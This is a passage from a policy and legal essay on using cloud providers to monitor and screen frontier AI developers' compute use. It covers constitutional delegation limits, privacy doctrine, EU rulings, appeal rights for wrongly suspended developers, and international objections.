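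Cloud providers can supply that second set for OpenAI and Anthropic, which each rent from several of them. A developer that wanted to hide a large run would need every provider involved to stay silent or be deceived, and those providers compete with one another. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* that it matters how an intermediary is selected and by whom. Developers will keep choosing their own cloud providers, so a safety regulator should at least choose the inspectors who check the providers' records. At Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, where the same management runs both the developer and the data centres, those inspectors would be the only independent check.

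## Is it legitimate to give private companies this public task?

Even honest and well-supervised cloud providers might be the wrong bodies to police AI developers. One objection is that nobody elected them. Another is that customers would lose protections they have against the state, such as the right not to have officials search their files without good reason. Foreign governments also object that American companies would be policing developers worldwide. A scheme could answer one of these objections without answering the others.

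### Large firms as enforcers

Governments already make large companies enforce the law against other businesses. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how US regulators had done this in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals over the previous two decades. These companies, which Van Loo calls enforcer-firms, have to write the right to inspect business partners into their contracts, and pressure or drop partners that break the rules.

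Capital One, a large credit card issuer, became an enforcer-firm in 2012. It had hired an outside call centre whose staff sold extra products to cardholders with poor credit. Some told customers the products were free or implied they were compulsory, and customers paid about $140 million for them over two years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found nothing wrong with the script Capital One had supplied, but blamed the bank for not stopping staff who departed from it. Capital One paid a $25 million penalty and couldn't recover the money from anyone else. It also had to inspect such contractors on site, keep the right to drop them, and get the Bureau's approval for its supervision policy.

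The Bureau gained inspectors it didn't have to pay for. It had 416 staff to examine all the banks it supervised, while Goldman Sachs alone had about 950 people in compliance. The drawback is less accountability. A US agency must usually publish its draft rules, consider comments and release records on request. A company that writes and enforces similar rules through its contracts has none of these duties, and courts rarely review what it does.

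Van Loo thought enforcer-firms might still be more independent than auditors, because they usually pay the businesses they police or control something those businesses need. Only the second reason applies to a cloud provider, because the developer pays it. Van Loo also hoped that consumers could put pressure on enforcer-firms by taking their business elsewhere, while admitting that people seldom switch banks or social networks. This would hardly work with AI chips, because the people worried about a dangerous model aren't the customers renting 30,000 chips.

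The public would therefore have to rely on an agency to watch the cloud providers, which is Van Loo's main recommendation. The Bureau has shown that this can work. Its examiners found that credit reporting companies weren't properly checking the businesses that supplied their data. About two years later, in 2017, the Bureau reported that the companies had improved and were refusing data from some suppliers.

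### How much power can the government hand over?

The US Constitution limits how far the government can let private parties govern others. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and working hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that these producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would regulate. In 1940 the Court approved a revised law under which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, and an agency could accept, change or reject them.

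In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund will need. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then decides what share of their revenue phone companies must pay (25.2% at the start of 2022). The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board and makes the final decision, and anyone who objects to the company's actions can ask the FCC to review them afresh. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates, but the Court thought this irrelevant as long as the estimates had no effect without the FCC's approval.

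A cloud provider doesn't govern anyone by keeping records or reporting usage, and if it turns away customers who lack an official certificate, it is only applying the regulator's decision. Even when a provider refuses a customer on its own judgement, it normally isn't using public power, because businesses can generally choose whom they serve.

The constitutional risk grows if the law makes one provider's judgement binding beyond its own data centres. Suppose a provider decides that a start-up's model is too dangerous, and the law then bars every other cloud from serving that start-up. One company, possibly a competitor, would have shut the start-up out of the market. A committee of cloud providers that wrote binding rules for all developers would resemble the coal producers of 1936 even more closely.

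A regulator can avoid this problem by keeping the final decision for itself and offering a fresh review to anyone affected. The 2025 ruling makes this easy, perhaps too easy, since it would apparently let a regulator approve every refusal without reading the file. The ruling also concerned financial estimates, and courts may be stricter about enforcement. In 2024, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a private horse-racing authority could investigate and punish people who broke its rules. In June 2025, the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of the FCC ruling.

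### Records in someone else's hands

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States against unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. But the amendment has protected records much less once a business holds them.

Banks challenged the Bank Secrecy Act in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974). The Supreme Court held that requiring a bank to keep records of transactions it took part in is not a search. It also upheld the duty to report large cash transactions. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed but warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

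Two years later, in United States v. Miller, the Court considered the case of a man whom officials suspected of making untaxed whiskey. They had obtained his cheques and deposit slips from his banks without a warrant. The Court held that he had no protected interest in these records because he had taken the risk that the banks would pass them on, a principle lawyers call the third-party doctrine. In 1978 Congress gave individuals and small partnerships a right to notice of many federal requests for their bank records. This right would be a poor model for protecting AI companies, because it doesn't cover corporations or extend to suspicious activity reports.

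The Supreme Court began to narrow the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records of where a man's phone had been over several days. It required a warrant because the records revealed so much about his life and because nobody can realistically avoid creating them. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the protection to two hours of location data, which police investigating a bank robbery had obtained from Google. Google's service recorded users' positions to within 20 metres about every two minutes. The defendant had switched the service on, but the Court didn't think he had agreed by doing so to share his movements with the police.

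A cloud provider's billing records still look much like the deposit slips in *Miller*. A company that rents 30,000 chips deliberately tells its supplier how many it wants, and the number reveals nothing about anyone's private life. But the majority in *Chatrie* compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Training data and model weights stored in the cloud fit that description far better than billing records do. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally, so even usage records may eventually be open to challenge.

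Technical readings fall in between, because a provider can use them to infer what kind of job a customer is running. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered a similar case from Naperville, Illinois, where the city's electricity utility recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search, because the readings could reveal what people did at home. But it found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't looking for crimes. The claim to privacy is weaker in a data centre than in a home, so a court would probably allow the regulator to collect similar readings for safety purposes.

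### When a company's search counts as the state's

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company can normally search a customer's files without a warrant if its contract allows it. If officials could order companies to carry out these searches, they could easily get around the Constitution.

Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989) closes much of that gap. Federal rules required private railways to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents, and allowed them to test workers who had broken certain safety rules. The Supreme Court treated both kinds of test as government searches. The optional tests counted as searches because the government had overridden conflicting union agreements, made clear that it wanted the tests, and claimed a right to the results. But the Court upheld both kinds of test without requiring warrants, because they served railway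 safety rather than ordinary criminal investigation.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) considers how such principles would apply to AI. Lu would let the government require providers to report facts they already have, such as a customer's payment details or the time and size of a training run. A rule becomes a problem when it requires a provider to access encrypted work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and sell confidential computing, so they often can't read what a customer stores or runs.

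Lu argues that a customer who encrypts its data has a reasonable expectation of privacy, much like someone who locks a briefcase. If a provider broke the encryption only because a law required it to, with no business reason of its own, a court could treat the provider as the government's agent. Courts have mostly rejected that conclusion when online companies look for images of child abuse, because US law requires them to report the images they find but not to search for any. Lu thinks the 2024 draft rule on cloud customers wouldn't have made providers government agents either, because it required them to report training they knew about but not to search for it.

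Some appeals courts have held that officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee looked at. If a cloud provider's software flagged a training run as suspicious, officials might likewise need a warrant to examine the underlying data. Requiring customers to consent in their contracts may not help, since courts disagree about whether people give up this protection by accepting terms of service.

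*Chatrie* came after Lu's article and strengthens this part of the argument. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code, and the Fourth Amendment has never stopped police from deciphering a code. A customer may no longer need to refute Kerr if its files remain its own wherever it stores them.

Lu says much less about whether a government search of this kind might be lawful anyway, as the railway tests were. The Supreme Court also allows warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated trades, including mining and firearms sales. A court might therefore accept a narrow inspection of a frontier developer's training code, particularly if a neutral official could review the demand first. In 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because it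 gave hotels no chance to seek such a review.

The purpose of an inspection matters too. In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected a South Carolina hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients, because the hospital had designed the policy with the police and passed on the results. A safety regulator would be in a weaker legal position if it put its files in a database that hundreds of police agencies could search, as FinCEN does with bank reports.

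Lu's second argument is that forcing a provider to write decryption software would violate its freedom of speech, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and the software would contradict the provider's privacy promises. This seems less convincing than the first. The court that issued the best-known ruling supporting the argument later withdrew it, and the dispute over whether Apple had to help the FBI unlock an iPhone ended in 2016 without a decision on the free speech question. Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap, and no court has struck that down as compelled speech.

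Lu's argument about opinions is stronger. The government can generally make companies disclose plain facts, but a provider that must judge whether a model could help hackers is giving an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, for much the same reason. Reports limited to chips, dates and hours would avoid this problem and most of the privacy problems.

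### The EU's limits on blanket records

European courts have objected to making companies keep some records, even if no official ever looks at them. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The data covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In 2016 the Court held that member states couldn't impose the same general duty, even to fight serious crime. It relaxed this somewhat in 2020, allowing blanket retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security, and targeted retention in other cases.

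These rulings would give an AI company only modest protection, because they mostly rest on the rights to privacy and the protection of personal data. In 2010 the Court said that a company can rely on these rights only so far as its name identifies a person. A record that a company used 32,000 chips in March contains no information about any individual. Companies can still rely on EU rules on trade secrets and the freedom to run a business, but governments can usually restrict these protections more easily.

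The people who own a company have more protection. In 2022 the Court struck down a rule that opened national registers of company owners to the general public, though authorities and banks kept their access. A European compute regulator could therefore collect owners' names but should be careful about publishing them. Covering 200 large customers would also be much safer legally than covering every cloud user, because a duty to identify and track ten million customers would look a lot like the blanket retention that the Court has rejected.

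### A developer wrongly refused

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report said he might be on a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. He wasn't on the list, but the credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. More than 8,000 people in the lawsuit that followed had similar alerts on their files.

Suppose the same thing happens to a start-up 40 days into a 90-day training run on 32,000 chips. Screening software matches one of its directors with a person of the same name on a restricted list, and the cloud provider suspends its account. The start-up still pays about $1.5 million a day for the chips. Its options depend on the legal basis for the suspension.

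| Basis for the suspension | Who tells the start-up? | What reason does it get? | Where can it appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own terms | The provider | Whatever the provider chooses to give | The provider, then a court if the contract was broken |
| A law requiring a certificate, which the regulator withdrew | The regulator | The regulator's reasons | The regulator, then the courts |
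| A direct order to the provider | Possibly only the provider | The order, unless it is secret | The courts, if the law lets the customer sue |
| Export controls | Usually the provider or chip seller | Often little detail | Mainly the agency itself |

The first case is the worst for the start-up. The Constitution requires the government to give people a fair process before it takes something valuable, but a private company has no such duty. Van Loo notes that courts have refused to treat even electric utilities and nursing homes as part of the state. Contracts also commonly let a provider suspend a customer during an investigation, so the start-up might lose in court.

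This could tempt officials to suggest that a company refuse a customer instead of ordering it to. The Supreme Court put some limit on such pressure in 2024, when it held that a New York regulator couldn't coerce insurers into dropping the National Rifle Association because of its political views. But a start-up would find the pressure hard to prove, particularly if an official made the suggestion by telephone.

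The last row of the table matters for anyone who wants to add AI safety duties to export law. US courts can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that review. A developer wrongly refused under export law would therefore have fewer rights than one refused under a new safety statute.

Secrecy makes an appeal even harder. If compute providers had to hide their reports from customers, as US banks do, a provider that had reported the start-up before suspending it couldn't legally give the real reason for the suspension. The start-up wouldn't know what mistake to correct, even though a copy of the director's passport might settle the matter in an hour.

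A developer that learns of a report could delete records or copy its model elsewhere, but it can't move a job on 32,000 chips as fast as a launderer can move money. The law could therefore let a provider keep a suspicion-based report secret for a short time, such as 30 days, which a judge could extend. The US has a similar rule for searches that police carry out without immediately telling the owner. If the provider wanted to cut off service, it would have to give a reason. Routine reports about size and dates need no secrecy, and the developer could receive a copy.

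Developers should normally get notice before a suspension. Five days' notice would let a developer that had broken the rules complete another 5.6% of a 90-day training run, while a wrongful five-day suspension would cost an innocent developer about $7.7 million. A regulator could reasonably accept the five-day delay unless a model is already doing damage.

### Policing other countries' developers

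Foreign developers have less protection than American ones. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover a US search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Foreign developers also can't vote in American elections. They often have little choice of supplier, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo.

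Some governments in Europe and Asia were already uneasy about this dependence. Allison and Triolo expected them to object that Washington could order an American cloud provider to cut off a foreign AI customer without others knowing how it decided. They compared the 2024 draft rule to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps US courts obtain data companies store abroad. That law had caused a political backlash in France, and many Europeans also remembered Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Allison and Triolo warned that the cloud plan could encourage European rules that favour local providers, and give privacy campaigners new grounds to challenge data transfers to the United States.

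A case from India shows that these worries are realistic. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara, although India had not. Nayara sued in Delhi and Microsoft restored the services within days, but a smaller company might not have had the lawyers to act so quickly.

A cloud provider could also face conflicting laws. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when their access would conflict with European or national law. An American provider required to report a French developer's training run to the US government might be unable to obey both American and European law.

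The allies' objections are somewhat self-interested. Allison and Triolo suggested that the French criticism partly reflected the influence of Mistral AI, a French developer with access to President Macron. They also noted that the draft's reporting duty would at first have affected only a handful of foreign companies, and that most of the important AI developers in friendly democracies had already volunteered to give the US government information about their training. But a company that volunteers information can stop, and its own government can object. It would be harder for the company to withhold the information, or for its government to block it, once an American supplier had to do the reporting.

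### The case for using companies anyway

Cloud providers and chip firms already decide who gets compute. They can refuse customers under their own terms, and Nvidia limited its cloud customers' Chinese business before the government announced a limit of its own. A screening law could make these decisions more democratic, because elected legislators would set the threshold and the grounds for refusal, and customers could point to a public rule if a provider misapplied it. This holds only if the law is specific, because a statute requiring providers to refuse "irresponsible" developers would leave the choice with the companies and add the state's authority to it.

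A scheme limited to the largest AI customers would also affect very few people directly. The 200 companies in the narrow scheme have lawyers and can afford to appeal, unlike most people whom banks report. But shutting down a model could also affect others, such as a university or hospital that depends on it.

Companies can also protect their customers from the state. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that large technology companies restrain government surveillance by insisting on formal procedures and going to court, lobbying for tighter laws, and designing products that leave them with less data to hand over. Microsoft spent more than four years resisting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, until the CLOUD Act ended the case. Google no longer keeps users' location history on its own servers, so a warrant for it would now return no data,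 according to NC Criminal Law.

This benefit is real, but customers cannot count on it. After 2001 several telephone companies helped the National Security Agency with surveillance that no court had authorised, and Congress later gave them immunity. Microsoft and Google were defending the trust of a huge number of users, whereas a cloud provider has less reason to fight for a single start-up, especially one whose models compete with its own. A company that is good at resisting excessive demands can also use that skill against reasonable demands from a safety regulator.

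### Which safeguards answer which objection?

| Objection | Safeguards | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody elected the firms | A statute that sets the threshold and the grounds for refusal; a regulator with the final say; yearly figures on refusals and appeals | Providers still decide how hard to look |
| Customers lose protection against the state | Reports limited to facts the provider already has; a court order for code and data; limits on police access; written reasons and a quick appeal | Courts haven't settled how far technical readings are private |
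| One country's firms police the world | Developers report to their own governments, and clouds only confirm that they have done so | Countries outside the agreement |

Some safeguards help with one objection but not another. Publishing figures on refusals would let voters see how the system works, but it wouldn't help a start-up that urgently needs its chips back. Strict American privacy rules might protect every US developer but leave a French one without a remedy. The regulator would have to publish refusal totals rather than case files, because the files would expose commercial secrets that the privacy rules protect.

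An appeal body would need engineers, the power to restore service within days, and no links to the cloud provider. It could be small, since it would hear at most ten cases a year if the regulator reviewed 200 customers and suspended 5% of them. It should be able to award compensation, because a developer that wins after 20 days has already lost about $31 million. Without compensation, a provider risks a fine if it serves a customer it should have suspended but faces no penalty for suspending one wrongly, so it will tend to suspend when in doubt.

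The international objection is the hardest to meet because other governments would have to cooperate. Allison and Triolo proposed starting with a small group of allies, whose governments would share selected information under agreed rules. They thought China would be difficult to bring in, but more likely to accept a multilateral scheme than one designed in Washington. Until such an agreement exists, the United States could impose safety duties only on developers that train on its territory, and notify a foreign developer's government before ordering a cloud provider to cut off that developer.
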